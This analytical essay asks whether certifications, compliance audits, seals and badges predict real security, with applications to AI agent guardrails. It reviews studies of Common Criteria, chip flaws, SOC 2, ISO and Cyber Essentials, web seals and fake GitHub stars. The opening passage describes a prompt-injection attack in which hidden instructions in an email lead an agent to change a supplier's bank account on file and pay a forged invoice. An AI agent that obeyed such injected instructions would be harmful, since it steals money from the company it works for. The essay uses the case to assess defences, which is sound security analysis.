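Kyverno, a graduated policy engine, can enforce rules on an agent's machines, but those rules would not stop the email agent from paying a forged invoice, because the agent would be using an approved program in the normal way. Suppose the company places a different engine, which graduated on the same criteria, between the agent and the payment system, and writes one rule that refuses any payment to an account not on file.

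Assume that all 2.5 false payments the company otherwise expects each year would go to new accounts. If the agent cannot change supplier records, the engine stops all of them and protection is 1.

But suppliers sometimes change banks, and the company may let the agent update their bank details to save staff time. An attacker who has studied the company can then write hidden instructions that make the agent change the supplier's account on file before it pays the invoice. The engine compares the payment with the new record and approves it. If the tailored attacks use this trick and the copied ones don't, the company should still expect 1.6 false payments a year. Protection falls to 1 − 1.6/2.5 = 0.36.

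The company might also start the engine in a trial mode that logs forbidden payments without blocking them, and then forget to change the setting. The engine would then give no protection unless someone read the log in time to stop the payments.

The engine has the same code, audit and graduated status in all three cases. The company could find out which case it is in by sending its agent a few forged invoices, using test accounts.

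## Do laboratory-certified products have fewer flaws?

Common Criteria certification requires much more of a vendor than an automated score or a foundation's approval does. A licensed laboratory examines the product itself, often for months. The scheme has run since about 2000, so researchers can compare its certificates with flaws found later. FIPS 140, a US government standard, takes a similar approach to cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts and signs data. The research covers products such as smartcards, operating systems and databases. Its findings apply to AI safeguards only by analogy, because no study has covered them.

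### From security target to certificate

An evaluation starts with the security target, a document in which the vendor describes the product, the threats it should resist and the conditions in which customers will use it. The document also lists two kinds of requirements. Functional requirements cover what the product must do, such as recording which user caused each event in a log. Assurance requirements cover what the evaluator must do to check this, such as trying to break in with a stated level of skill and resources. The assurance requirements determine the evaluation assurance level (EAL).

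A vendor can, but doesn't have to, take both lists from a protection profile, a ready-made specification for one type of product. Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier found in *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice* that on average only 14% of certified products followed a protection profile. Two databases with the same EAL may therefore have passed checks on quite different functions.

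The laboratory checks the product against the security target, and a national body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), issues the certificate. The certificate covers one version of the product in stated configurations. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that most evaluations cost hundreds of thousands of euros. At EAL4 the process can take one to two years, and by then the vendor has often released a newer version.

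The vendor of the email agent's input filter could complete this certification process with a security target that covers only two functions, logging every email the filter blocks and allowing only administrators to change its settings. The laboratory could rigorously confirm both without testing whether the filter blocks a hostile invoice.

### Rigour of the check and strength of the product

An EAL rates how thoroughly the laboratory checked the vendor's claims. A product can earn a high level even if those claims are very modest. The best-known example is Windows 2000, which Microsoft announced in October 2002 had received an EAL4 certificate. The protection profile behind it assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and covered only inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system's security. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro translated this as advice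 not to connect the computer to the internet or use it for email. The certificate could therefore be correct but of little use to a company that did both.

Shapiro was developing a rival operating system, and the essay is a polemic. Its claim that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all is overstated, because the Common Criteria's assurance requirements include penetration testing. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained that people often exaggerate what an EAL means for a product's security. Shapiro concedes that the profile was the most complete one then available for operating systems, and that commercial Unix systems were no better. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) called the certified Windows "securable", meaning that a competent administrator could make it secure.

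Later certificates have had similar gaps. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a network camera that was certified on the assumption that attackers could not connect a malicious device to its local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network connection.

### Certificates compared with known vulnerabilities

The main purpose of *sec-certs* was to compare certificates with vulnerability records on a large scale. Janovsky and colleagues collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the Common Criteria website and used a program to search for each product in the US National Vulnerability Database. The program accepted a match if the vendor and main version number agreed and the product names were similar enough. Two of the researchers checked the results for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were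 correct.

That figure doesn't show how many matches the program missed. It found a database entry for only 13% of the certificates, partly because many products have none. It linked at least one vulnerability to 88 active certificates (5%) and 274 archived ones (7%). Of the vulnerabilities it found, 59% became public after the product's certification date.

Janovsky and colleagues then compared each certificate's level with the vulnerabilities disclosed while the certificate was valid. They used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative value means that higher levels tended to go with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities.

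| Level compared | Number of vulnerabilities | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Configuration management capabilities | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Flaw remediation | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The EAL barely predicts how many vulnerabilities a certified product will have. Some individual requirements predict this slightly better, and their correlations are statistically significant because the sample is large, but a correlation of −0.08 is too weak to help a buyer choose.

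The results for severity are more encouraging, though Janovsky and colleagues overstate them by calling them strong. A correlation of −0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in ranks. It also rests on at most 362 certificates, because a product without recorded vulnerabilities has no average severity. The comparison doesn't control for product type, and a small device with one job might have both a higher EAL and milder flaws than an operating system.

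This analysis can't separate the effects of individual requirements, because each EAL combines many that tend to get stricter together. Vulnerability assessment, in which the evaluator attacks the product, has almost the same correlations as configuration management, which is largely about keeping track of versions and changes. The correlations therefore don't show that vulnerability assessment does more good than paperwork.

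Flaw remediation, which covers the vendor's procedures for handling reported flaws, correlates positively with the number of flaws. Vendors with better procedures may simply publish more of their flaws. The statistical test was only for negative correlations, so it could not have detected this one.

Smartcards are missing from these comparisons because their makers rarely report flaws to the national database. The program found only two distinct vulnerabilities for the whole category. Smartcards make up 72% of active certificates at EAL4 or above, according to *Chain of trust*, so the correlations leave out most of the products that went through the stricter evaluations.

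### Two flaws in highly certified chips

For smartcards and similar chips, the best evidence comes from individual failures. The German company Infineon makes secure chips for identity cards, passports, laptops and login keys. Each chip stores a secret key and uses it without revealing it.

*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, 2017) disclosed a flaw, known as ROCA, in the software that many of these chips used to create keys for RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature. The software chose its numbers too predictably, so an attacker who had only the public half of a key could calculate the secret half, at a cost of up to about $40,000 for a common key length and $76 for a shorter one. The flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices with FIPS 140-2 certificates and Common Criteria certificates above EAL5. The paper estimates that it affected at least tens of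 millions of devices.

Certification may have missed the flaw because evaluators confirm that a product carries out a function securely, which doesn't establish that the function is secure in every way. RSA's *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), a blog post from a security company, gives this explanation and another, that evaluators ignore everything outside the stated target. The second fits less well, because Infineon said that BSI had certified this very function and that the process had found no mathematical weakness (quoted in Bernstein and Lange, *Reconstructing ROCA*, 2017). Bernstein and Lange didn't know whether BSI had never demanded a justification for Infineon's method or had received a flawed one and failed to notice.

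Secrecy probably contributed. Nemec and colleagues, who found the flaw, complained that the Common Criteria award extra points to products whose designs are hard for attackers to obtain. Infineon's method seems never to have had a public review. The researchers found the flaw without seeing the design, by statistically analyzing a large number of keys the chips had produced. Outsiders can test a guardrail in much the same way, by sending it many emails and studying which ones it blocks.

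The flaw also spread to other certified products, because vendors often build one certified product on another. One affected chip had links to 77 other certified products, directly or through a chain. Estonia used the flawed software in its identity cards. Ansper (2017) covered the episode in a slide headed "Certified is not Secure". In June 2017, an official notice named two products that used the same software on a different Infineon chip, but Estonia only learned of the problem in early September, shortly before an election with electronic voting.

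The second flaw lasted much longer: it existed for 14 years and went undetected through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of vulnerability assessment. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that the time Infineon chips took for one step in creating a digital signature varied slightly with the secret numbers involved. An attacker with a few minutes of physical access to an opened device could record its electromagnetic signals and later work out the secret key. Roche extracted a key this way from a YubiKey 5, a popular login device, which would allow an attacker to clone it.

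If each of 80 independent evaluations had even a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would be 0.95^80, or less than 2%. The evaluations were probably not independent. Laboratories can reuse results from earlier evaluations of related products, and evaluators of the same type of chip presumably look for the same known attacks. Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on the algorithm, which other specialists had considered safe. Buyers should therefore be careful about counting each renewal as new evidence. If each yearly audit of a guardrail used the same set of attacks, passing the tenth audit would add little evidence beyond passing the first.

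### Patches and fixed certificates

A certificate can make it harder to fix a flaw after researchers disclose it. If a vendor changes the evaluated part of a product, the original certificate doesn't cover the new version. The vendor can ask for a maintenance update if the change is minor, but a significant change requires another formal evaluation. Vendors can therefore either fix a flaw and lose the certificate, or keep the certificate and sell the flawed version. Kaluvuri and colleagues think it obvious that vendors will choose the fix.

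In Kaluvuri and colleagues' data, only 22% of certified products were under a maintenance agreement. Among databases certified at EAL4 with some extra requirements, 25% of the maintained products had known vulnerabilities, compared with 85% of the unmaintained ones. This seems to support maintenance strongly, but the groups were probably small, since one of their charts lists only 13 databases at this level. Vendors that pay for maintenance may also be more careful in general. Kaluvuri and colleagues also did not check whether the flaws affected the certified configurations.

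Maintenance doesn't guarantee a repair either. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates that followed the disclosure of a vulnerability. One contained an instruction to users to keep a vulnerable feature switched off. Another fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified three years earlier. Several contained a claim that the flaws were out of scope, with the reasons given in a report that the public can't see.

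With EUCLEAK, the certified version of Infineon's software was less secure than the patched one. Infineon had a working patch by July 2024, but as far as Roche knew in September, it had not yet passed certification. Every earlier version appeared to be vulnerable, and the software on most chips already in use cannot be updated. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had switched to its own software in May, and *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) confirms that keys with the new version are not vulnerable. Owners of older keys could not install it.

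Red Hat, which sells software to companies and supports the *sec-certs* project, would like certifiers to be less strict about minor flaws. Its head of product security, Vincent Danen, argues that vendors should concentrate on flaws that are both harmful and likely to be exploited (Ukrop, 2025, *Security certification research highlighted at the International Common Criteria Conference*). This would mean fewer urgent changes to certified products, though it would also save Red Hat money.

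This problem would be worse for guardrails, because their vendors have to respond to new attacks as well as flaws in their own code. Suppose a laboratory certifies the email filter when its protection is 0.36, and a year later attackers have reworded half of the 36 copied attacks that it used to catch. If the company keeps the certified version, those 18 now get through, each with a 2.5% chance of producing a false payment. The company should expect 18 × 0.025 + 1.6 = 2.05 false payments, compared with 2.5 without a filter, so protection has fallen to 0.18. An updated filter might still provide 0.36, but the laboratory would not have examined it.

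Updates can also do harm. An update might miss attacks that the old version caught, and the company would have no certificate for the new version. A practical compromise is for the vendor to run the same tests on every release and publish the results, and for a laboratory to check periodically that the tests are sound.

### Certified and uncertified products

Certified chips could have serious flaws and still be much safer than uncertified ones, so ROCA and EUCLEAK don't prove that certification is worthless. Roche, who breaks such chips for a living, advises people to keep using the affected devices, because the EUCLEAK attack requires physical access, expensive equipment and technical skill. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports a severity score of only 4.9 out of 10. An affected login key still protects against stolen passwords, which are a far more common danger than cloned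 keys.

But this advice compares having a secure chip with not having one, rather than a certified chip with an equally well-designed chip that never went to a laboratory. The large studies, *sec-certs* and the analysis by Kaluvuri and colleagues, contain only certified products, so they can show whether a higher level goes with fewer flaws but not whether certified products have fewer flaws than others. Without an uncertified group, nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio for holding a certificate. Even with one, researchers would have to allow for vendors' reasons for seeking certification, which may include a need to look trustworthy.

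Nemec and colleagues advised owners of devices affected by ROCA to create their keys with other software, such as the open-source OpenSSL library, and then copy them onto the chip. For that one task, the open-source library was safer than the certified chip, though the chip might still have been the better place to store the keys.

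## Do compliance certificates go with fewer breaches?

A Common Criteria laboratory examines a product, while the accountants and certification bodies that issue SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates mostly examine the company that runs the product. Researchers have compared a few reports and certificates of this kind with breaches, insurance claims and known flaws, but only for general company security. The figures on AI agents show how many vendors list such reports and certificates and how few publish safety tests.

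### Inside a SOC 2 engagement

The vendor of the email agent's input filter would first choose which system the report covers. It could include the web service that customers use and leave out the machines on which its engineers train the filter. Mimecast's *Why SOC for Cybersecurity Matters* explains that SOC 2 audits measure controls for specific systems, and that accountants offer a separate examination that covers a company's whole security programme. The vendor also chooses the criteria, except for security, which is always included. *SOC 2 Penetration Testing*, a guide by the security company BreachLock, lists availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy as optional.

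The vendor then describes the system and lists its controls. The criteria set aims, and each company decides how to meet them. One control might be that a second engineer approves every change to the filter's code. For a type 1 report, the auditor checks that this control exists on one date and is suitable for its purpose. For a type 2 report, the auditor picks a sample from a list of all the changes made over several months and checks that a second engineer approved each one.

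A sample can miss failures. If 5% of changes went through without approval, a random sample of 25 changes would include no unapproved ones 28% of the time (0.95^25). Failures that the auditor does find are listed in the report as exceptions. The overall opinion can still be favourable if the auditor thinks they aren't serious enough to change it, so a buyer has to read past the first pages to find them.

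The report may also list controls that the customer has to operate. In a study published on Mondaq, a website for articles by professional firms, 81.9% of SOC reports listed between 0 and 20 of these controls. One control in the filter's report might be to send email attachments, as well as the text, through the filter. The company that sent its PDF invoices straight to the model would have found its mistake there. A similar list covers what the vendor expects of its own suppliers, such as the company whose language model the filter uses.

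### What an ISO certificate adds

ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for information security. DNV, which issues the certificates, explains in *ISO/IEC 27001 Certification* that they cover an organisation's management system, meaning its routines for finding risks, deciding how to handle them, assigning responsibility and checking the results. DQS, another certifier, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as extending the same discipline to the risks of AI. An ISO certificate states only that the management system meets the standard within a defined scope, whereas a type 2 SOC 2 report lists the controls the auditor tested and the results.

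Under ISO/IEC 42001, the filter's vendor might record the risk that attackers will reword their emails and decide to accept it for now. The auditor would check only that the vendor had followed its process and had reasons for its decision.

The company buying the filter has other questions:

- What share of hostile invoices does it stop, and what share after an attacker has reworded them?
- How many genuine invoices does it block?
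- Do emails go through unread when the filter is overloaded?
- How much could an attacker still steal?

Neither SOC 2 nor the two ISO standards require anyone to answer these questions. BreachLock notes that SOC 2 doesn't even require a penetration test. A vendor can come closer to answering them by choosing a suitable control for its SOC 2 report, such as running 500 known attacks against the filter before each release. The auditor would then look for evidence that someone ran the attacks. But unless the vendor had also set a pass mark, a filter that stopped 50 of them would satisfy the control as well as one that stopped 490.

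### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Cyber Essentials, the British scheme for basic company security, has the most striking outcome figures of any compliance certificate. The government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024) describes the scheme's five groups of controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malicious software, and security updates. For the basic certificate, a firm completes a self-assessment, a board member signs it and an assessor reviews it. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems. Both certificates last a year.

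The evaluation repeats an estimate, based on 2022 claims, that certified organisations made 80% fewer insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. By the scheme's tenth anniversary, the figure had risen to 92%. In a speech published by the UK government, the cybersecurity minister said "we can now prove" the scheme's effectiveness. According to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the 92% figure comes from the provider of the free insurance included with certification.

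Comparing holders of the same policy is sensible because it leaves out firms with no insurance to claim on, but it doesn't make the certified and uncertified groups alike. Certified firms get the policy free, and some may forget they have it. Uncertified firms presumably paid for theirs, perhaps because they expected trouble, and are more likely to remember it after an attack. The groups may also differ in size and industry.

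The percentages could also rest on very few claims. If 10,000 uncertified policyholders made 12 claims, in line with one insurer's overall frequency, a 92% reduction would mean about one claim among 10,000 certified policyholders. A second claim would cut the reduction to 83%, so the rise from 80% to 92% may be due to chance. Still, forgetfulness probably doesn't explain all of a fivefold difference. Certified firms probably suffer fewer losses, though the certificate may not be the reason.

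The government's evaluation did not measure breaches, so it can't show whether certified organisations have fewer of them. Pye Tait Consulting explains that a firm may rarely or never experience an attack, and may not want to disclose one. It surveyed 606 organisations with current or lapsed certificates and 516 that had never been certified. In the first group, 82% were confident that the controls protect against common threats. The second group was about as confident in its own security, which Pye Tait Consulting attributes to overconfidence. Certificate holders received the survey largely through the bodies that had certified them, so satisfied customers may be over-represented.

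The minister also said that organisations that require the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents involving those suppliers. In the evaluation, published the same day, only 8% of certificate holders had noticed such a reduction, and 57% found it too difficult to judge.

The survey gives evidence of selection. Certificate holders thought it highly likely they would have adopted the controls anyway. The most common main reason for getting certified, given by 35%, was that government contracts required it. About 31% of large British businesses have the certificate, compared with 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. Certified firms are therefore larger and perhaps more careful than others, so a simple comparison of breaches could make certification look more or less protective than it is.

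The evaluation also cites a 2015 predecessor of the test on invented firms. In that earlier test, the controls dealt with 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet, while firms without the controls were protected against none. Most real firms already have a firewall and some automatic updates, so they would gain less from certification than this comparison suggests.

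### ISO 27001 and SOC audits

The results for ISO/IEC 27001 are mixed. Øyvind Toftegaard, a Norwegian researcher, studied how it affected the technical security of electricity grid operators. *Øyvind Anders Arntzen Toftegaard*, the researcher's NTNU web page, reports a significant positive effect for small operators, an inconclusive result for medium-sized ones and a negative effect for large ones. Small operators may have had few security routines before they sought the certificate. Large ones may already have had them, in which case certification would mainly have added paperwork. But Norway has a limited number of grid operators, so a handful of unusual companies could produce the same pattern.

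PECB, which sells certification, has advertised that no company with ISO/IEC 27001 certification had one of the largest data breaches of 2014 and 2015. This is weak evidence because few companies were certified (22,349 in 2013, by PECB's own count). If 5% of the large companies at risk were certified and certification made no difference, a list of ten breaches would include no certified company about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

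Investors have reacted differently to Cyber Essentials, a British certificate, and ISO/IEC 27001, an international one. Malliouris and Simpson, in *The stock market impact of information security* (2019), examined share prices around 145 Cyber Essentials awards and 76 ISO/IEC 27001 certifications. Compared with the prices they would otherwise have expected, prices rose after the Cyber Essentials awards and fell after the ISO certifications. Share prices reflect expected profits, so investors may simply have thought the ISO certificate cost too much. The two samples also cover different firms and years.

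Research on SOC audits focuses more on who buys them than on what happens afterwards. Schoenfeld found in *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* that about 29% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, receive a SOC audit. Companies that manage data for other businesses are more likely to receive one. These companies are also attractive targets, which would distort a simple comparison of breach rates.

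Schoenfeld linked SOC audits to about $900,000 a year in extra audit-related fees, or roughly 3,000 hours of work. In one report, on Amazon's cloud services, the auditor examined 92 controls. Schoenfeld reasons that if managers act rationally, the benefits must be worth at least the fee. But much of the benefit could come from keeping contracts that the company would otherwise lose, and a company would pay for that even if the audit did nothing for its security.

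The best evidence that an audit can prevent breaches comes from financial statement audits rather than compliance certification. Accountants who check a public company's financial statements also have to test controls on the computer systems behind the figures. *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2023) draws on the US audit regulator having started inspecting different audit firms at different times. After an auditor's first inspection, its clients became less likely to have a data breach than the clients of auditors still waiting for theirs. The paper also found that when one client of an auditor had a breach, the auditor's other clients were less likely to have one later.

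Liu interprets this as auditors giving useful warnings and making managers take controls more seriously. Both could happen in a SOC 2 audit. However, Liu studied public companies whose auditors faced inspection by a regulator, and a young AI vendor's SOC 2 auditor may work under much less pressure. If audit quality matters this much, two SOC 2 reports with the same wording can deserve quite different levels of trust, even leaving aside allegations that some reports were false.

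### A deliberately flawed shop

Online shops that accept payment cards have to meet the card industry's data security standard (PCI DSS). Many must have an approved company scan their website regularly. Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested these scans in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020). They built an online shop called BuggyCart, with vulnerabilities they could switch on and off, and submitted it to six scanning services that cost between $250 and $2,995 a year. None fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and shops with serious flaws could still pass.

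This design avoids most of the difficulties with breach data because the researchers knew which flaws the shop had and didn't need to wait for an attacker to find them. They were in effect measuring the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the share of ineffective safeguards that get the mark. If all sound shops and 80% of flawed ones pass, the ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25, and a customer learns very little from a pass. Improving the written standard would not help unless the scanners also enforced it.

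Rahaman, Wang and Yao then built a lightweight scanner for live shops. They found at least one violation of the standard on 94% of the websites, and 86% had a violation that should have disqualified them. These percentages suggest that the weak scans of BuggyCart were not peculiar to the test. They don't show how many shops lost card data, and many of the violations may never have led to a theft.

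Researchers could test the issuers of AI certificates in the same way. They could submit a guardrail that lets through a known set of attacks and see which issuers approve it.

### Why a short list may predict better

In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, their review of 18 field studies, Woods and Seymour extracted 128 results linking particular security measures to incidents or losses. The most consistent predictor was the size of a firm's attack surface, meaning the number of places where an attacker could try to get in. Firms can reduce it by closing unused services and tightening settings. The second most consistent predictor was how quickly firms install security updates.

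Some individual results are large. In data from the insurance broker Marsh, firms that tightened their systems' settings were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim, compared with 2.92 times for firms that controlled administrators' accounts and 1.56 times for firms that filtered email. The email figure covers ordinary filtering to protect staff, so it does not measure the effect of guardrails for agents. The insurer Coalition found that firms running software its makers no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely to make a claim.

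Cyber Essentials requires firms to address the top two predictors, while ISO/IEC 27001 gives them more freedom to choose controls that suit their own risks. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 53 organisations had ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. With so few organisations, the true share could be from about 29% to 55%. Even so, a buyer who sees the ISO certificate can't assume that the vendor has all of these basic controls.

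The Israeli survey had similar results. Gandal and colleagues estimated that using 18 of the 20 precautions in the survey, instead of 13, would lower the chance of an incident from 81% to 58% for large firms using cloud services. The six basic precautions had a larger estimated effect (38 percentage points, compared with 23), though for a slightly different group of firms. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a few simple measures.

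*Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, from the research centre CACR, also favours a short list for practical reasons. When CACR helped design a security assessment for local governments in Indiana, it decided that it could not reasonably apply any existing standard in full.

In their review, Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has the control, and they doubt that making particular controls compulsory would reduce risk. For example, a firm can truthfully report that it uses a second login step even if half its staff are exempt. A short list of controls is therefore most useful if an assessor checks the firm's systems directly, as in Cyber Essentials Plus. Management routines also matter, because someone has to keep installing updates after the assessor has left. In a doctoral thesis, Toftegaard recommends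 combining managerial and technical requirements.

The rankings may not be stable either. Risk Academy's *Incident response, MFA, and EDR rank as top controls* reports that the second login step, which came last in Marsh's 2023 study, was among the top controls in Marsh's next one. The threats may have changed, or firms may have started using the control more thoroughly. The first result may also have been a fluke, because Marsh tested each control separately and didn't account for other differences between firms.

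The case for short lists is plausible but indirect, because none of these studies compares breaches at firms with Cyber Essentials and firms with ISO/IEC 27001. A buyer also cannot simply apply the same list to an AI agent, because closing unused network services does not protect the agent from a hostile email it is supposed to read.

### Certificates and safety tests for AI agents

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information about 30 prominent AI agents as of the end of 2025. They read documentation, policies and research papers but did not test the agents, and they gave the developers four weeks to correct mistakes.

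| Public information found | Agents (out of 30) |
|---|---|
| Compliance with at least one standard or law | 25 |
| Bug bounty or process for reporting flaws | 18 |
| AI safety framework | 15 |
| Sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 |

The first row counts developers' claims of compliance with laws such as Europe's privacy regulation, as well as with SOC 2 and the ISO standards, so fewer than 25 agents may hold a certificate. Of the 30 agents, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about third-party testing. At least 20 agents (25 + 25 − 30) therefore have a compliance claim but no published internal safety results.

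When a test result is missing, the developer may still have run the test and kept the result private or shared it with large customers, and only four developers sent Staufer and colleagues substantive comments. But a buyer who relies on public information will usually find a compliance page and no figures on how the agent behaves under attack. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only 4 of the 13 agents at the highest levels of autonomy had published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

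Compliance claims are now too common to separate good agents from bad ones. Four of the five agents without one come from companies incorporated in China, whose compliance may not be public. Of the 25 agents from companies incorporated elsewhere, 24 have a claim. Suppose 12 of those 25 are effective, and the one without a claim is not. Seeing a claim would then raise a buyer's estimate of the chance that an agent is effective from 12/25, or 48%, to 12/24, or 50%. Particular certificates could still be more informative, because fewer agents may have them.

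In the Index, HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use to build agents for their own work, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code both list SOC 2, so a buyer who screened vendors by SOC 2 alone would treat them the same. But the two differ in how much safety information is public. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tested Breeze for weaknesses but gives no method or results, while Claude Code was the only agent for which Staufer and colleagues found information in all eight of their safety categories. Publishing more gives a buyer something to check, though it doesn't make an agent safer.

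The Index also lists known incidents or reported security concerns for eight agents, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot Studio and Perplexity's Comet browser. None of the eight comes from a company incorporated in China, so at least seven of them must have a compliance claim. This overlap may only reflect detection bias, since these are some of the best-known agents on the market.

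## Do seals and "verified" badges point to safer tools?

Many seals and badges require much less work than an audit. A website could once get a privacy seal largely by assessing itself, and the publisher of a code-editor extension can get a "verified" badge by proving that it controls a web domain. Weak vendors can therefore get these marks as well as good ones. Studies of seals and badges mostly cover websites and ordinary software. Since 2026, studies have also covered tools for AI agents, though few of those tools are safeguards.

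### Privacy seals and adverse selection

The TRUSTe and BBBOnLine programmes let websites display a privacy seal for a yearly fee. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, looked for their members among about half a million popular sites. The data on how sites behaved came from SiteAdvisor, a company that entered a new email address in each sign-up form it found and counted the messages each address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

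| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy, with seal | Untrustworthy, without seal | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% | 2.4 |

The last column is calculated from Edelman's counts. A ratio below 1 means that untrustworthy sites were more likely than good ones to have the seal, so a visitor who saw TRUSTe's seal should have trusted the site slightly less. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for traffic and type of web address, and also among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which can fail more of SiteAdvisor's tests. The BBBOnLine result is much less certain. At the general rate, we would expect about seven of the 287 sites with its seal to be untrustworthy. Edelman found three, and the difference is not statistically significant.

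Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, meaning that seals tend to attract the sites that most need to look trustworthy. A site that sends its visitors a lot of junk mail has more to gain from a seal than a famous shop that already has customers. A strict examination would keep such a site out, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. One member, Maxmoolah, promised "free" gifts, and a test address given to it received 485 emails a week. BBBOnLine also required a satisfactory record of handling complaints and membership of a local business bureau. This process was slow, and BBBOnLine issued only 631 certificates before closing the programme to new applicants.

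Edelman suggests that visitors are slow to stop trusting a bad seal, so later members can profit from the reputation of the first ones. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These figures are approximate, because Edelman judged each site's past by its later behaviour.

TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. The objection is fair, since TRUSTe's rules did not limit adware or how many emails a site could send. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But a mismatch between the rules and the tests would more likely produce a ratio near 1 than 0.45.

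### Security seals and what the scanners missed

Security companies sell a different kind of seal, for websites that pass regular automated scans. In *Clubbing Seals* (2014), Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues found 8,302 sites with seals from ten providers. They matched 2,238 of these with unsealed sites of the same category and nearly the same popularity, then compared nine outward signs of good or bad security practice. Only three differed by more than chance would explain, and sealed sites did worse on two of them. For example, 6% of sealed sites had a standard protection against forged form submissions, compared with 12% of unsealed sites. Such signs are only indirect evidence of security, but they give no reason to prefer a sealed site.

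Van Goethem and colleagues also asked 1,000 sealed sites for permission to attack them. Nine agreed. The researchers spent at most one working day on each and found severe flaws in seven. At three of the four shops in this group, they could order goods or services at prices they chose. This shows that a sealed site can have serious flaws, but not that sealed sites are worse than others, because the researchers didn't test a group of unsealed sites for comparison.

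They then built a shop with twelve planted flaws, much like the one in the later BuggyCart test of payment-card scans, and bought or borrowed seals from eight providers. The best scanner found five of the 11 flaws it could reasonably have looked for. Two scanners found none, and four flaws went undetected by all eight. If every insecure site had just one of those 11 flaws, chosen at random, the best scanner would pass 6/11 of the insecure sites, so its seal would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.8. The ratio would be 1 for the two scanners that found nothing.

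The seals could even help attackers. If a scan found a flaw and the site's owner didn't fix it in time, most providers made the seal invisible. Ordinary visitors would hardly notice, but an attacker could check sealed sites every day and target those whose seal had disappeared. Over two months, Van Goethem and colleagues saw seals appear or disappear on 333 sites.

### Badges backed by a check

Software projects often display badges on their front pages. Some show the result of an automated check, such as whether the latest version passed its tests. Others only state information, such as the project's coding style, or invite readers to a support chat. Trockman, Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds across 294,941 npm packages in *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding* (2018).

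Packages with a quality-assurance badge had 18 times the odds of having any tests, but many of these badges come from services that run a project's tests, so the size of the test suite is a better comparison. Trockman and colleagues compared sizes using Cliff's delta, the chance that a random package with the badge has a larger test suite than a random package without it, minus the chance that it has a smaller one. It was 0.55 for quality-assurance badges and 0.30 for badges that mainly give information.

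The gap was narrower for upkeep. Packages with a badge that tracks outdated dependencies had 27% higher odds of having all their dependencies current, and those with an information badge had 17% higher odds. From the overall rate of 37%, those increases would give rates of 43% and 41%. Perhaps maintainers add badges during a general tidy-up. Dependencies became much fresher around the time a project added its first badge, then gradually aged again, though more slowly in projects with a dependency badge.

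Projects that displayed a support badge actually took 30% longer to close reported issues, even after controls for the number of issues, but only 397 of the packages in this comparison had one.

A badge backed by a check is a better sign than one without, but the buyer still needs to know what the check covers. A "tests passing" badge can appear on a guardrail's repository even if the tests never send it an attack. The OpenSSF Best Practices badge rests on maintainers' own answers, so it is closer to a statement of intent.

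### Bought stars

Users of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, can star a project, and many developers treat the number of stars as a sign of quality. Merchants sell stars in batches of 50 or 100. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (2024), He, Kapravelos and colleagues searched for accounts that starred one project and then became inactive, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within a month of each other. They found about six million suspected fake stars between July 2019 and December 2024, and 18,617 projects that had probably run a campaign to get them.

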